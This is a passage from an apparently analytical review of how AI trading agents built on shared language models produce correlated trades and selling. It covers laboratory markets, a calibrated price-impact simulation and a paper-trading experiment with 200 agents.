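Suppose 32 agents use this rule. The chance that most of them trade in the wrong direction is below 1% if each has its own signal, but if they share one signal, there is a 30% chance that all 32 do. No agent copies another in either case, so their trades would be just as similar if each agent ran in isolation. Real funds fall between these two cases because many buy the same news feeds but also have their own information.

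The traders were also told which colour was good news, whereas in a real market an agent has to work out from a text whether the news is good. Hansen and Lee exclude monoculture from their study, but they acknowledge that traders who use AI to interpret information may end up with more similar signals.

One variation of the experiment shows what a shared misreading might look like. It replaced white and blue with green and red, which already have meanings in finance. The models traded much as before when green meant good news and red meant bad news. With the meanings reversed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision backwards, even though the instructions explained the colours, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was hardly affected. If every trader in a market had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they would all have sold on good news because they misread the colours in the same way.

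### Which models trade depends on the wording

Ross and colleagues, like Hansen and Lee, let only one model trade in each market. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, put a fixed mix of three model families in the same market. Five agents used Llama 3.1 8B, five used Qwen 2.5 7B and five used Mistral 7B, all small models that anyone can download. Each agent had a mandate, such as preserving capital or looking for opportunities. The researchers changed only the wording of a company announcement and recorded which agents traded.

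In one announcement, a company was cutting 20% of its staff. This lowered its operating costs by 25% and made its cash last longer, but it was losing one of its three development teams and its sales were behind plan. The factual version contained little else, while the explanatory version also spelled out the consequences and described how traders were reacting. Another announcement, about a share issue that would raise money but increase the number of shares by about 30%, also had a factual version and an original version with this kind of interpretation. The table shows the total orders in the announcement round across 30 markets for each version.

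| Announcement | Mistral: buys / sells | Qwen: buys / sells | Llama: buys / sells | Buys minus sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs, factual | 21 / 0 | 5 / 67 | 7 / 20 | −54 |
| Layoffs, explanatory | 112 / 0 | 9 / 51 | 4 / 19 | +55 |
| Share issue, factual | 12 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 6 / 46 | −26 |
| Share issue, original | 40 / 0 | 0 / 66 | 10 / 13 | −29 |

The explanatory text raised Mistral's share of the orders about the layoffs from 17.5% to 57.4%, even though a third of the agents used Mistral throughout. With equal numbers of agents, a family's share of the orders is its rate of participation divided by the sum of all three rates:

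$$\text{share}_f=\frac{a_f}{a_{\text{Mistral}}+a_{\text{Qwen}}+a_{\text{Llama}}}.$$

With the new wording, Mistral's rate rose from 14.0% to 74.7%, while Qwen's fell from 48.0% to 40.0% and Llama's from 18.0% to 15.3%. Because Mistral only bought and the others mostly sold, the agents as a group switched from selling to buying. Doubling all three rates would have increased the number of orders without changing the mix.

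The mix also changed drastically for the share issue, but this time net orders barely moved. Under the original text, Qwen made 66 sales, compared with none under the factual text, while Mistral made 28 more purchases and Llama sold much less. Total orders almost doubled, from 66 to 129, but net sales only rose from 26 to 29. The change would not have shown up in the balance of orders alone, or in a count of which models the agents used.

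These opposing orders depended on having several families in the market. Li and Bandyopadhyay repeated the original share-issue announcement with 15 agents of a single family and counted orders over three rounds. The Mistral agents submitted 159 buy orders and no sell orders, while the Qwen agents submitted 215 sell orders and no buy orders. All 30 Mistral markets and all 30 Qwen markets were completely one-sided, compared with 4 of the 30 mixed markets.

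Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing what happens when everyone uses the same base model, and the effect is large. The agents had different mandates and amounts of cash, yet among agents sharing a model, all those that traded did so in the same direction. The model determined that direction, and agents built on Mistral and Qwen traded in opposite directions after reading the same text. Requiring every agent to use one "safe" model would not have prevented a one-sided market.

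The agents' views varied more than their orders, however. Li and Bandyopadhyay sampled the reasons that ten Mistral agents gave for not trading on the announcement, and seven of the ten were pessimistic about the stock. In one batch, Mistral agents told to preserve capital never traded on the announcement, while those told to look for opportunities did so in 26 of 41 cases. Different instructions therefore reduced the number of identical orders, but they produced no orders in the opposite direction.

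Li and Bandyopadhyay ran a larger study to check whether the effect extended beyond two announcements, and fixed its main hypothesis and statistical test in advance. They wrote six new announcements, including a customer contract, a patent licence and the sale of a division. Each announcement had two versions with the same three sentences of facts, and one version added a favourable and an unfavourable judgement of those facts. They compared 1,500 pairs of markets for each announcement, then repeated the comparison with texts that one of them had written independently from the same facts.

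The added judgements changed the mix of families in both rounds of the study. The test scores the evidence against the hypothesis of no change and requires at least 20, and the scores were about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 7 × 10<sup>40</sup>. On average, 21% of the orders for an announcement moved from one family to another in the first round and 14% in the second. But it is hard to predict which families will gain, because the same ones gained in both rounds for only three of the six announcements. For the sale of a division, Qwen gained 18 and then 21 percentage points, but for the patent licence, Qwen and Llama swapped gains and losses between rounds.

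The effect on buying was more consistent. In the first round of the study, the two extra sentences reduced the average number of purchases per market from 4.6 to 1.3, and agents' net purchases fell from about six shares to none. Net purchases fell for all six announcements in both rounds. The families mostly shifted in the same direction, unlike in the share issue. Because the extra sentences also made the text longer, the study can't separate the effect of the judgements from the effect of length.

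The three models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and more capable models tend to make more similar errors. If leading models from different developers respond to an announcement the same way, a mixed market would have fewer of the opposing orders that Mistral and Qwen placed here. In the first two experiments, other traders were ready to buy or sell 300 shares at almost unchanged prices, so even completely one-sided orders moved the price by no more than half a unit. Because the asset had no known value, nobody can tell whether the buyers or the sellers were right.

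### When thirty copies disagree

Selling is most dangerous when each investor's best choice depends on what the others do. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, studied such a case, a fund whose investors can ask for their money back. The fund has 50 investors, 30 of whom must decide whether to redeem their shares now or stay. Redeeming pays 1. But the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to pay out 1, because buyers demand a discount, and those who stay bear the loss. If W investors redeem, each of the others receives

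$$\frac{50-1.25\,W}{50-W}\times 2\theta,$$

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures the fund's prospects.

When θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody redeems, 1.00 if 20 investors do, and only 0.79 if 29 do, so an investor should redeem only if they expect more than 20 others to. Below a θ of 0.5 it is always better to redeem, and above about 0.77 it is always better to stay. Between those values, everyone redeeming and no one redeeming are both stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what the investors expect of each other.

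Anand and colleagues sent the same prompt to DeepSeek's R1 in 30 separate requests, with the randomness setting at zero. All 30 responses chose the better option when there was a clear one, but they split in the middle range, where there wasn't. The model's written reasoning before each decision showed that it correctly worked out how many redemptions would make staying a bad choice, but that its expectations of others varied. It sometimes assumed that everyone would stay because that was best for the group, sometimes expected the others to play safe, and sometimes gave both choices equal odds.

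The copies had the same network and the same prompt, so only tiny numerical differences between the requests can have made their decisions differ. Such differences matter when the model gives competing choices nearly equal probability. Traders that share a base model therefore act most alike when the evidence clearly favors one choice, and least alike when the question has no single right answer.

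The disagreement largely disappeared when Anand and colleagues withheld θ and gave each investor its own slightly inaccurate estimate of it. At a θ of 0.55, all 30 copies now reasoned that everybody would redeem if their own estimate was below some cutoff. Sixteen ended up on one side of the cutoff and 14 on the other only because their estimates differed. If all 30 had received the same estimate, this rule would have put them on the same side. Anand and colleagues did not test that case, but funds with a common data supplier would face it.

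Weaker coordination can turn a full run into a partial one, but it can also leave many investors in a fund that most of the others are abandoning. It also makes the outcome harder to predict. Wording again had an effect, with fewer copies redeeming when the prompt described the same choice in abstract terms, without mentioning a fund.

For comparison, Anand and colleagues ran the same game with Q-learning, an older type of algorithm that learns by trial and error and doesn't use a language model. These investors coordinated well, but when the fund could fail and pay nothing, they learned to redeem even when staying was clearly better on average. An algorithm that stays and loses everything lowers its estimate of what staying is worth. It also experiments less as training goes on, so it has fewer chances to correct that estimate. Language models avoided this problem by calculating the expected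 payoff.

The two kinds of algorithm behaved differently, so knowing that a trader is an AI is not enough to predict whether it will run. Anand and colleagues tested no mixed groups, so their results do not show what would happen if both kinds of algorithm owned the same fund, or if the language models came from different developers.

### Bubbles, shared sources and similar internals

Traders can also go wrong together by creating a bubble. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used a classic experiment in which people regularly push prices far above any reasonable value. The asset pays an average dividend of 0.7 per period and cash earns 5% interest, so the asset is worth 0.7/0.05, or 14, in every period. Each market had 20 copies of the same model.

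With Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, prices typically stayed within about one unit of 14. With GPT-3.5, the typical error was about 5 because the price kept rising. Grok-2 produced a bubble followed by a crash. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the price fell well below 14 before recovering. Human traders did much worse than any of these models, with a typical error of about 21. As in Li and Bandyopadhyay's single-family markets, the direction of the collective error depended on the model.

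Henning and colleagues also ran three markets with four copies each of six models. Two stayed close to the right price, but the third had a noticeable bubble, so mixing models did not guarantee accurate prices. Three markets are too few to say how often this happens, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier. The language models also varied less in their trading strategies than people did. This similarity does no harm when the right price is easy to calculate, but it would matter more if the models all made the same mistake in calculating it.

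Many agents retrieve documents before they decide, which can also make them more alike. If they search one archive with similar questions, they will tend to read the same passages. The shared commentary used by Ross and colleagues is an extreme case, since every agent received identical text every round. In a milder case, a 2026 experiment by Lee and Park cited by Li and Bandyopadhyay, market commentary shifted the prices that language models set in a simulated industry, but the size of the shift depended on the model family. Text from a common source seems to push agents in the same direction, but by different amounts.

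Other researchers have compared models' internal representations, the long lists of numbers a model computes from its input before it produces an answer. Ross and colleagues cite a 2024 hypothesis by Huh and colleagues that these representations become more similar as models grow, even across developers, because the models are learning to describe the same world. This could explain why capable models make similar errors, but Koepke and colleagues dispute the evidence for it in a 2026 paper. Similar representations would not be enough to produce identical trades, since Anand and colleagues' 30 investors had the same internals and still chose differently in the middle range.

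### What these markets leave out

None of these agents could borrow. An agent that lost money in Ross and colleagues' market had less cash for later purchases, but no broker demanded repayment and no risk limit forced it to sell. The loop gain was therefore close to zero unless agents chose to sell because the price had dropped. The redemption game is closer to forced selling because the fund has to sell assets when investors leave. But the percentage discount is the same however much the fund sells, and the lower price doesn't hurt any other fund.

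Most of the designs also had only one asset, so they couldn't reproduce losses like those of August 2007, which came from overlapping long and short positions in many stocks. Agents choosing among thousands of stocks might overlap less than these experiments suggest, or they might all pick the same well-known companies.

The other traders in these markets did not adapt. When misleading commentary drove the price far below the true value, a well-informed investor could have made a large profit by buying, which would have pushed the price back up. These markets had no such investor because all the traders were language models. An adaptive trader could also make the mispricing worse. Someone who knew which model most funds used could test different wordings of a news story on it, buy or sell first, and then publish the version that triggered the most orders.

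Real market makers also adapt. When they notice that all the orders are going the same way, they usually charge more for taking the other side, or stop trading, as some apparently did on 8 August 2007. In contrast, the market maker in Ross and colleagues' market kept its buying and selling prices 0.5% apart no matter how one-sided the orders became, and the liquidity provider in Li and Bandyopadhyay's larger study kept trading while it adjusted its price by a fixed amount per share.

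## A calibrated simulation of AI advisers selling together

The agents in the experimental markets had no borrowed money and no risk limits, and they usually traded a single asset. Kohli's simulation adds automatic risk rules and a choice of 20 stocks, but it also leaves out borrowing. Its agents follow fixed formulas instead of using language models, and Kohli sets the correlation between their views to match measurements of real models. The simulation can therefore show how a given amount of similarity would affect prices, but not how language models would behave in a crash.

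### What a simulated adviser does each day

Each agent manages one client's money, with a normal shareholding of between 30% and 90% and the rest in cash. Every day it forms a view of each stock's prospects. Apart from a term for recent price trends, the view is proportional to

$$\sqrt{1-h}\left(\sqrt{\rho_x}\,\beta+\sqrt{1-\rho_x}\,\eta_m\right)+\sqrt{h}\,u,$$

where β is common to all agents, η<sub>m</sub> is common to those that use provider m, and u reflects the individual client. With h at 0.4 and ρ<sub>x</sub> at 0.48, the client's part makes up 40% of the variance, the provider's part 31% and the common part 29%.

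The agent holds a little more of the stocks it favours, but it updates these choices only when the client talks to it. Clients are more likely to do so after big market moves, with a 25% chance of a conversation the day after a move of the usual size and a 55% chance the day after one three times as large.

Agents apply their risk rules every day, even when there is no conversation. Half of the agents have a volatility target. For a client who normally has 60% in shares, the target is 12% a year, so if the portfolio's estimated volatility reaches 16%, the agent keeps only three-quarters of the shares. The target is proportional to the client's normal shareholding, so cautious and bold clients all reach it at the same time, when the volatility of shares passes about 20%. Thirty percent of agents have a loss rule that halves the client's shares after the portfolio falls 15% from its peak. Agents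 try to complete their trades on the same day.

Suppose share volatility has been 16% and the market falls 5% in a day. The agents' common formula gives the latest day a weight of 6%, so their volatility estimate rises to about 25%. Every agent with a volatility target then tries to sell about a fifth of its client's shares. If agents manage 5% of the market, these orders come to roughly three-quarters of a normal day's trading volume.

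The agents' orders then move prices according to

$$F_t=0.95\,F_{t-1}+q_t,\qquad d_t=Y\,\sigma\,\operatorname{sign}(F_t)\sqrt{|F_t|}.$$

Here q<sub>t</sub> is the agents' net buying of a stock as a fraction of its normal daily volume, F<sub>t</sub> is the part of their past and present orders that the market has not yet absorbed, and d<sub>t</sub> is how far they have pushed the price from where it would otherwise be. Selling three-quarters of a day's volume of a stock that usually moves 2% a day lowers its price by 2% × √0.75, or 1.7%. The rest of the price movement comes from historical returns between 1990 and 2022, which Kohli cuts into stretches averaging 20 days and joins in random order.

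### Measured and assumed inputs

| Input | Baseline | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Returns without agents | 20 large American stocks, 1990–2022 | measured |
| Provider concentration | 0.66 | measured, from chatbot referrals |
| Correlation between providers' views | 0.48 | measured on seven models |
| Trading volume | the market's whole value once a year | within the measured range of 68–165% |
| Price impact | square root, with Y = 1 | form measured, size probably high for American stocks |
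| Client's part of each view | 40% | assumed |
| Agents' share of the market | 5%, varied from 1% to 15% | assumed |
| Volatility targets | half of the agents, one common threshold | assumed |
| Loss rules | 30% of the agents, at a loss of 15% | assumed |
| Speed of trading | same day | assumed |

The simulation bases only the agents' views on measurements of AI systems. It uses assumptions for how many agents have risk rules, how similar those rules are and how fast the agents trade, and these matter more for the whole market than the agents' views do.

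The correlation of 0.48 comes from Ross and colleagues' small panel. As a more extreme case, Kohli uses 0.78, from *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* by Chen, Green and colleagues (2024). They showed ChatGPT and Claude twelve monthly returns of the S&P 500 and asked whether the market would rise, fall or stay flat over the next six months. The models probably agreed partly because they saw identical numbers.

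Kohli also cites the study for the claim that language models extrapolate recent returns about three times as strongly as people do, whereas Chen and colleagues emphasise how similar the two are. The difference hardly matters here, because removing or tripling the simulated agents' extrapolation has little effect on the results.

### How much the agents deepen a bad week

For each five-day period, Kohli's simulation records how much the agents' own trading changed the index. The main outcome is the agent-caused fall that only 1% of periods exceed, in basis points (hundredths of a percent). Without agents, this figure would be zero even if the market fell sharply.

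The figure is 62 basis points when agents manage 1% of the market, 141 at 5% and 216 at 15%. An ordinary five-day move in these stocks' index is about 270 basis points, so agents managing 5% of the market add about half an ordinary week's move to a very bad week. They hardly affect ordinary volatility, so a regulator watching it would be unlikely to notice them. In one ten-year run, the index's annual volatility was 19.5% without agents and 19.7% with agents managing 15% of the market.

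Doubling the agents' share increases the figure by about 38%, close to the 41% that a square-root rule implies, so the increase is mostly a consequence of the impact rule. The levels are also imprecise. For the same baseline at a 5% share, Kohli reports 141 basis points from three runs in one experiment and 195 from four runs in another. Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable because they use the same market history and clients.

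Kohli compares the always-on agents with a slower robo-adviser, an automated service that manages portfolios by fixed rules. The robo-adviser uses the same views but reviews each client only once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. It applies the risk rules only at these reviews and ignores clients' reactions to market moves. The always-on agents cause bad weeks that are 1.47 to 1.90 times as severe as those under the robo-adviser. At a 5% share the ratio is 1.82, with a margin of 0.79 either way, so the true difference could be tiny or very large. The two designs also differ in several ways, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from faster trading alone.

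### Shared views and shared rules

By Kohli's formula, the views of all these agents are about as diverse as those of two unrelated investors. The whole market's figure for bad weeks barely changed as Kohli varied the agents' model-level views from unrelated to identical. When agents acted on their views more strongly, the figure was lower with a single provider (144 basis points) than with unrelated views (205).

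The effect on the index depends on whether the agents swap one stock for another or sell stocks for cash. Suppose they all come to prefer a drug company to an airline, and each sells $1,000 of the airline to buy $1,000 of the drug company. This crowding in single stocks pushes the airline's price down and the drug company's up, but the index, which contains both, stays about the same. If volatility then passes 20%, agents with a volatility target sell both stocks and keep the cash. With no purchases to offset the sales, the whole index falls. This market-wide liquidation can happen even if the agents don't agree about any company.

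To separate the two effects, Kohli split the agents' effect on each stock into the part that moved the index and the remainder. When agents acted more strongly on their views, extreme moves of single stocks relative to the index grew from 327 to 445 basis points, while extreme moves of the index itself barely changed, from 195 to 186. Risk rules mainly affected the index. Giving every agent a risk rule raised the index figure to 283, from about 190 in comparable runs, and giving agents different thresholds roughly halved it.

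A shared provider adds only a little to crowding in single stocks. When Kohli replaced the concentrated market with ten equal providers, extreme moves relative to the index shrank by 5%, give or take 3 points, among agents with strong views. The expected reduction is also small, about 10%, because the change lowers the average correlation between agents' views from 0.49 to 0.32, and price moves grow with roughly the fourth root of that correlation. In this simulation, how strongly agents act on their views affects crowding more than how many providers they use.

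Risk rules also matter so much in the simulation partly because Kohli gave every agent the same volatility threshold. If real platforms already choose different thresholds, their agents will sell together less than the simulated ones. It is still unclear how similar the rules of existing AI advisers are, and finding out would help explain market-wide selling more than another test of their language models would.

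The agents sell together mainly because they react to the same outside shock, and only slightly because their own sales trigger more selling. Even when Kohli gave every agent a risk rule and made price impact linear, the estimated loop gain was only 0.06, so feedback enlarged a fall by about 6%.

### How far the result depends on concave impact

Concentrated views lower the index figure because of the square-root rule. In an example with two stocks that each usually move 2% a day, the agents' earlier purchases and sales cancel out in each stock. Their risk rules then make them sell 4% of a day's volume in both, so each price falls by 2% × √0.04, or 0.4%.

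Suppose that, before these sales, the agents' shared views have left unabsorbed purchases of 12% of a day's volume in one stock and unabsorbed sales of the same size in the other. The first stock's price is 0.69% too high and the second's is 0.69% too low. The same sales then reduce the imbalance in the first stock to 8% and raise it to 16% in the second, so the prices are 0.57% too high and 0.80% too low. The average fall is about 0.12%, less than a third of the fall in the previous case. With linear impact, the average fall would be the same in both cases.

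When Kohli repeated the test with linear impact, the benefit of concentration mostly disappeared, but more concentration still did not make bad weeks worse. The claim that a shared provider does not increase market-wide selling is therefore more robust than the odd result that a shared provider reduces it.

The square-root rule has good support, at least for single large orders. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026), a study of 178 days of trading in Apple shares, finds that the rule fits much better than a linear one. *Co-impact* (Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues, 2018) examines how simultaneous orders combine, using 7.7 million orders from institutional investors. Prices responded to the square root of the investors' combined net orders, which is how Kohli applies the rule. But the rule fitted well only for orders between about 0.1% and 10% of a day's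 volume, and the simulated agents can sell up to a full day's volume at once.

Several results suggest that price impact is closer to linear when everyone is selling. Maitrier and Bouchaud (2025), in *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility*, explain how the impact of single orders can follow a square-root rule while prices respond roughly linearly to the market's total imbalance. *Diffusive in plain sight* (2026) predicts that impact becomes more linear when an order coincides with an imbalance in the rest of the market.

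Selling the whole market may also do more damage than selling one stock. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (Bouchaud, 2021) discusses estimates by Gabaix and Koijen that selling $1 of a single stock lowers its total value by about $1 in the long run, while selling $1 of the whole market lowers the market's value by about $5. By this estimate, selling 1% of the market would cause a lasting fall of 5%. Under Kohli's rule, the same sale would cause a fall of about 3%, and the agents' unabsorbed orders would halve in about 14 trading days.

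Kohli sets the constant Y to 1, which probably also makes the simulated price falls too large. Bouchaud puts Y at about 0.5 for American stocks, and the Apple study finds 0.69 before correcting for bias and 0.34 after. Halving Kohli's value lowers the figure for bad weeks at a 5% share to 93 basis points.

The simulation is also sensitive to buyers withdrawing. Kohli tried a version in which the agents' orders had up to twice the usual impact when the market was volatile, and the figure rose to 247. With up to three times the impact, prices collapsed without limit in one of three runs. The simulated market's stability depends on the assumption that buyers stay, which could fail when they are most needed. According to Khandani and Lo, market makers withdrew temporarily in August 2007.

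### When one error reaches many agents

The number of providers matters much more when a provider makes a serious mistake. Kohli made agents too pessimistic about returns for five days, as might happen after a faulty model update or a false story in a news archive that the agents search. Kohli compared each run with an otherwise identical one without the error.

| Agents affected | Largest fall in the index |
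|---|---|
| All agents, one dominant provider | 122 basis points |
| All agents, ten equal providers | 128 basis points |
| Users of one provider, 80% of agents | 105 basis points |
| Users of one provider, 40% of agents | 67 basis points |
| Users of one provider, 10% of agents | 19 basis points |

An error in one provider's model does more damage the larger that provider's share of the agents. Spreading the agents equally over ten providers cuts the damage by more than four-fifths compared with having one provider serve 80% of them. This doesn't help against an error that reaches all the agents, for example through a common data supplier. The sizes of the falls depend on how pessimistic Kohli made the agents, so only the comparisons between rows are informative.

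These tests also limit the finding about shared views. The agents' views normally concern which stocks will do better than others, and acting on them mostly moves money between stocks. Here the agents became pessimistic about returns in general, and the whole index fell. So shared views can cause market-wide selling if they are about the market as a whole. Language models may well share such views, since Chen and colleagues' correlation of 0.78 was for forecasts of the whole market. A more complete test would let the agents' opinions of the market vary together in ordinary times and have them act on those opinions as strongly as on their opinions of single stocks.

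### Replays of past crises

Kohli also replayed the daily returns from seven crises and added agents managing 10% of the market. The table shows how far an index of the 20 stocks fell from peak to trough without agents, and how much the agents changed that fall. The last column shows the most the agents lowered prices at any time during the crisis.

| Crisis | Fall without agents | Change due to agents, basis points | Largest push down, basis points |
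|---|---|---|---|
| 1998, Long-Term Capital Management | 25.3% | +253 ± 61 | 561 ± 85 |
| 2000–01, technology shares | 26.3% | +109 ± 75 | 351 ± 25 |
| 2008, financial crisis | 67.8% | −148 ± 26 | 604 ± 172 |
| 2011, euro crisis | 18.8% | +178 ± 37 | 343 ± 82 |
| 2018, volatility shocks | 23.2% | +88 ± 149 | 312 ± 82 |
| 2020, Covid | 39.7% | +858 ± 112 | 939 ± 102 |
| 2022, falling market | 17.8% | −15 ± 100 | 213 ± 23 |

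The agents do most harm in fast crashes. In 2020 they would have turned a fall of 39.7% into one of about 48%. In 2008 they would have sold early and begun buying back as volatility eased, before the market reached its lowest point. This would have made the final trough slightly shallower, although the agents would have pushed prices down by as much as 6% earlier in the decline. For 2018 and 2022, the margins of error are too wide to tell whether the agents made the trough deeper or shallower.

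The margins are 95% intervals from three runs per crisis. They cover random variation between runs but not uncertainty about the model itself. With agents managing 5% of the market instead of 10%, the extra fall in 2020 is 610 basis points instead of 858. The ratio of 858 to 610 is almost exactly √2, another sign of how directly the impact rule determines the size of the effect. A different impact rule could produce a much larger or smaller extra fall.

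Prices in real crashes also reflect trading by investors who already used similar rules. In *Volatility-targeting strategies and the market sell-off* (Vassallo, Hermans and Kostka, 2020), three European Central Bank economists calculated that, under one such rule, a typical fund that borrowed to invest in shares and bonds would have had to sell assets worth nearly 225% of its capital in March 2020. They thought such funds had probably contributed to the fall, but that the amount "remains hard to quantify". Kohli's replay adds the agents' sales to whatever these funds sold. If AI advisers replaced some of the funds instead of joining them, the extra fall would be smaller.

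### Why August 2007 looks different

Kohli's main measure is how far selling pushes down the index, so it would hardly have captured the losses of August 2007. On 7 and 8 August, the S&P 500 rose, while Khandani and Lo's simulated strategy lost about 16% of its capital at a leverage of eight.

A volatility rule based on the index would not have reacted either. The VIX, a measure of how much investors expect the S&P 500 to move, fell slightly on both days and jumped only on 9 August. Funds were selling because of losses on their own combinations of long and short positions. This was crowding in single stocks, which has little effect on the index in Kohli's simulation.

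The danger of such crowding depends on who owns the stocks. A client who owns all 20 in equal amounts loses almost nothing when ten fall by 1% and ten rise by 1%. A market-neutral fund with a leverage of six loses 6% of its capital if it is long the falling stocks and short the rising ones. In the simulation, agents with 5% of the market cause extreme single-stock moves of more than 3%. Such a move would not hit all of a fund's stocks at once, but a fund that follows the same model as the agents would hold many of the affected stocks.

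For leveraged funds, crowding in single stocks may therefore be the more relevant danger. The simulation includes no leveraged funds, and its clients cannot hold short positions, so it omits the process that made August 2007 so costly, in which losses forced one fund after another to close similar positions. If that process were included, shared views could lead to forced selling even while the index is calm. Kohli's finding that the number of providers has little effect on bad weeks applies to ordinary clients without debts. Testing whether it also holds for hedge funds would require adding borrowing and short positions to the simulation.

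## Evidence from live prices and real order flow

Language models can also be tested at live market prices, choosing among real stocks and reading real news. Most of these tests use paper accounts, where orders are simulated. They can show whether agents built on the same model pick the same stocks and sell them at the same time, but not how this affects prices. To study price effects, researchers have compared real investors' orders with and without access to ChatGPT.

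### Two hundred paper accounts

Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, gave 200 agents $100,000 of paper money each and let them trade for seven trading days, from 1 to 9 October 2026. Fifty agents ran on each of four models: Anthropic's Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers divided each family into five groups of ten:

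- an isolated group, whose members could not communicate
- a group with a competitive message board, which ranked members against each other
- a group with a collaborative board, which showed a team score
- a group with a collaborative board whose members could also wake a named colleague for an extra session
- a group whose members could read each other's notes but had no board.

Every agent's goal was to earn more than SPY, a fund that tracks 500 large American companies. They could buy SPY itself if they had no better idea. They were not instructed to agree with or copy one another, and every peer's post appeared below a warning that it was untrusted. The agents sent their research requests to helper programs, which ran on the same few models regardless of which model family made the decisions.

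All 50 Opus agents bought shares in TSM, the Taiwanese chipmaker, 46 of them on the first day. Ten of the 50 were isolated, and five of those ten bought at the same price in the same second when the market opened, probably because they had placed their orders beforehand. Among the isolated agents of the other families, five of the ten DeepSeek agents, two of the ten Grok agents and two of the ten Sol agents bought TSM. The isolated agents all had the same instructions, tools and research helpers, so the difference is most likely due to the model that made the decisions. TSM is only one stock, and a popular one, but this is good evidence that a shared base model can lead agents to the same position without any copying.

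To compare whole portfolios, Fayaz and colleagues calculated the overlap of two accounts,

$$O_{ij}=\sum_a \min(w_{ia},\,w_{ja}),$$

where w<sub>ia</sub> is the fraction of account i invested in asset a. If one account has 20% in TSM and 10% in Exxon, and another has 5% in TSM and 15% in Exxon, they overlap by 5% + 10%, or 15%. The table leaves out SPY and averages over all pairs in a group. It also shows the share of a group's sales that came within 30 minutes of another member's sale of the same stock.

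| Family | Overlap, isolated group | Overlap, four communicating groups | Sales within 30 minutes, isolated group | Sales within 30 minutes, four communicating groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 14% | 30–40% | 14% | 53–91% |
| Grok | 8% | 11–44% | 31% | 40–75% |
| Opus | 18% | 15–31% | 53% | 62–71% |
| Sol | 2% | 0–18% | 34% | 60–83% |

The isolated Opus agents were more alike than an overlap of 18% suggests. They kept 57% of their money in SPY and, if they were typical of their family, about 5% in cash, so the 18% that two of them had in common was nearly half of what they had invested outside SPY. Sol's overlap was low because its agents kept 82% of their money in SPY.

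The DeepSeek groups that communicated and the three Grok groups that used boards clearly overlapped more than the isolated groups running the same models. Three of the four communicating Opus groups overlapped slightly less than the isolated Opus group. Most of the overlap formed in the first two days. Each combination of model and channel had only one group, so an early favourite that arose by chance could account for some of the differences. In earlier simulations by Shi and Hollifield, which Fayaz and colleagues cite, isolated agents converged as much as communicating ones.

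### Who sold together, and why

The difference in selling was more consistent. In all 16 communicating groups, a larger share of sales came close in time to another member's sale than in the isolated group of the same family. This is weaker evidence than 16 independent results would be, because the comparisons rely on only four isolated groups. Some of the difference is also automatic, since a stock owned by ten members offers more chances for matching sales than one owned by two. Fayaz and colleagues therefore looked only at pairs of agents that had traded the same stock in the same direction on the same day. In 14 of the 16 groups, the pair's first such trades still fell within 30 minutes of each other more often than in the matching isolated group.

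The platform also made trades coincide by starting every agent's main session in the same part of the morning. This probably explains much of the 14–53% among agents that could not communicate. For example, five isolated Sol agents sold the chipmaker Micron within 21 minutes of each other, each citing its own test. Funds that run their agents at different hours might sell less closely together.

The morning sessions also made it possible to estimate the effect of seeing a single post. The platform could run only nine agents of a family at once, so the others waited in a queue whose order changed from day to day for reasons unrelated to their trading. Late starters could usually read what earlier ones had just posted, but two agents that started less than a minute apart could not see each other's posts. Seeing a post made an agent 6.8 percentage points more likely to reuse an eight-word phrase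 from it. The estimated effect on that morning's trades was 2.4 points, with an uncertainty range of −4.1 to 9.3, so seeing a post may have had no effect on trading.

Ideas about when to sell spread more slowly. On Opus's collaborative board, one agent proposed halving its holding of a semiconductor fund whenever the fund fell more than 2% behind SPY while certain other shares rose. Five members restated this rule within 80 minutes, and all ten were using it in their reasoning or notes by the next trading day. The ten agents also moved their automatic sell orders for TSM to between $438 and $442, eight of them to exactly $440. A fall to that level would have made most of the group sell at once, much as the shared volatility threshold did in Kohli's simulation.

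A small unwinding of this kind happened in one of Sol's groups. On 8 October, automatic sell orders for TSM went through in five accounts within 11 minutes, and the group's overlap dropped from 24% to 5%. But such orders accounted for only 37 of the 314 closely timed sales in communicating groups. Agents decided on most of the rest during sessions that ran at the same time.

Agents could also arrive at the same trigger separately. On the same afternoon, nine of the ten agents on Opus's competitive board set their bond-market warning at a gap of 3.5 percentage points between the yields of risky company bonds and safe government bonds. No post on that board had mentioned this level. It may have come from the shared model or from the research helpers. A regulator who looked only for messages between agents would have missed this overlap.

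### Agents that avoided the crowd

Some agents used what they knew about their peers to trade differently from them. In the Grok group that shared notes, at least five members wrote that certain stocks were crowded or that they would not copy their peers. The group had an overlap of 11%, close to the 8% of Grok's isolated agents, and earned the highest return of all 20 groups. Its members did not always act on these views, and one bought TSM minutes after calling it crowded.

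Seven members of Opus's collaborative board announced the prices, between $482 and $495, at which they would sell a third of their TSM shares. Three wrote that they had chosen higher prices than the others so that the group would not sell all at once. TSM never reached those prices, so the plan was not tested. The plan also covered only sales at a profit, and the group's automatic orders to sell if the price fell stayed bunched around $440.

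All ten agents on Grok's board with wake-up requests had bought Micron when one of them sold all its shares on 6 October because the price had reached its exit level. At least four others wrote that this was not their exit level, and no other agent sold Micron until 9 October. So a visible sale by one agent did not always lead others to sell.

Holding the same stocks made the members of a group gain or lose together. All ten members of that Grok group traded Micron and together lost about $13,300 on it. All ten members of the equivalent Opus group traded TSM and made about $6,000. On average, the 200 accounts gained 0.6% while SPY gained 1.9%, but seven days is far too short to tell whether agreement leads to worse investments.

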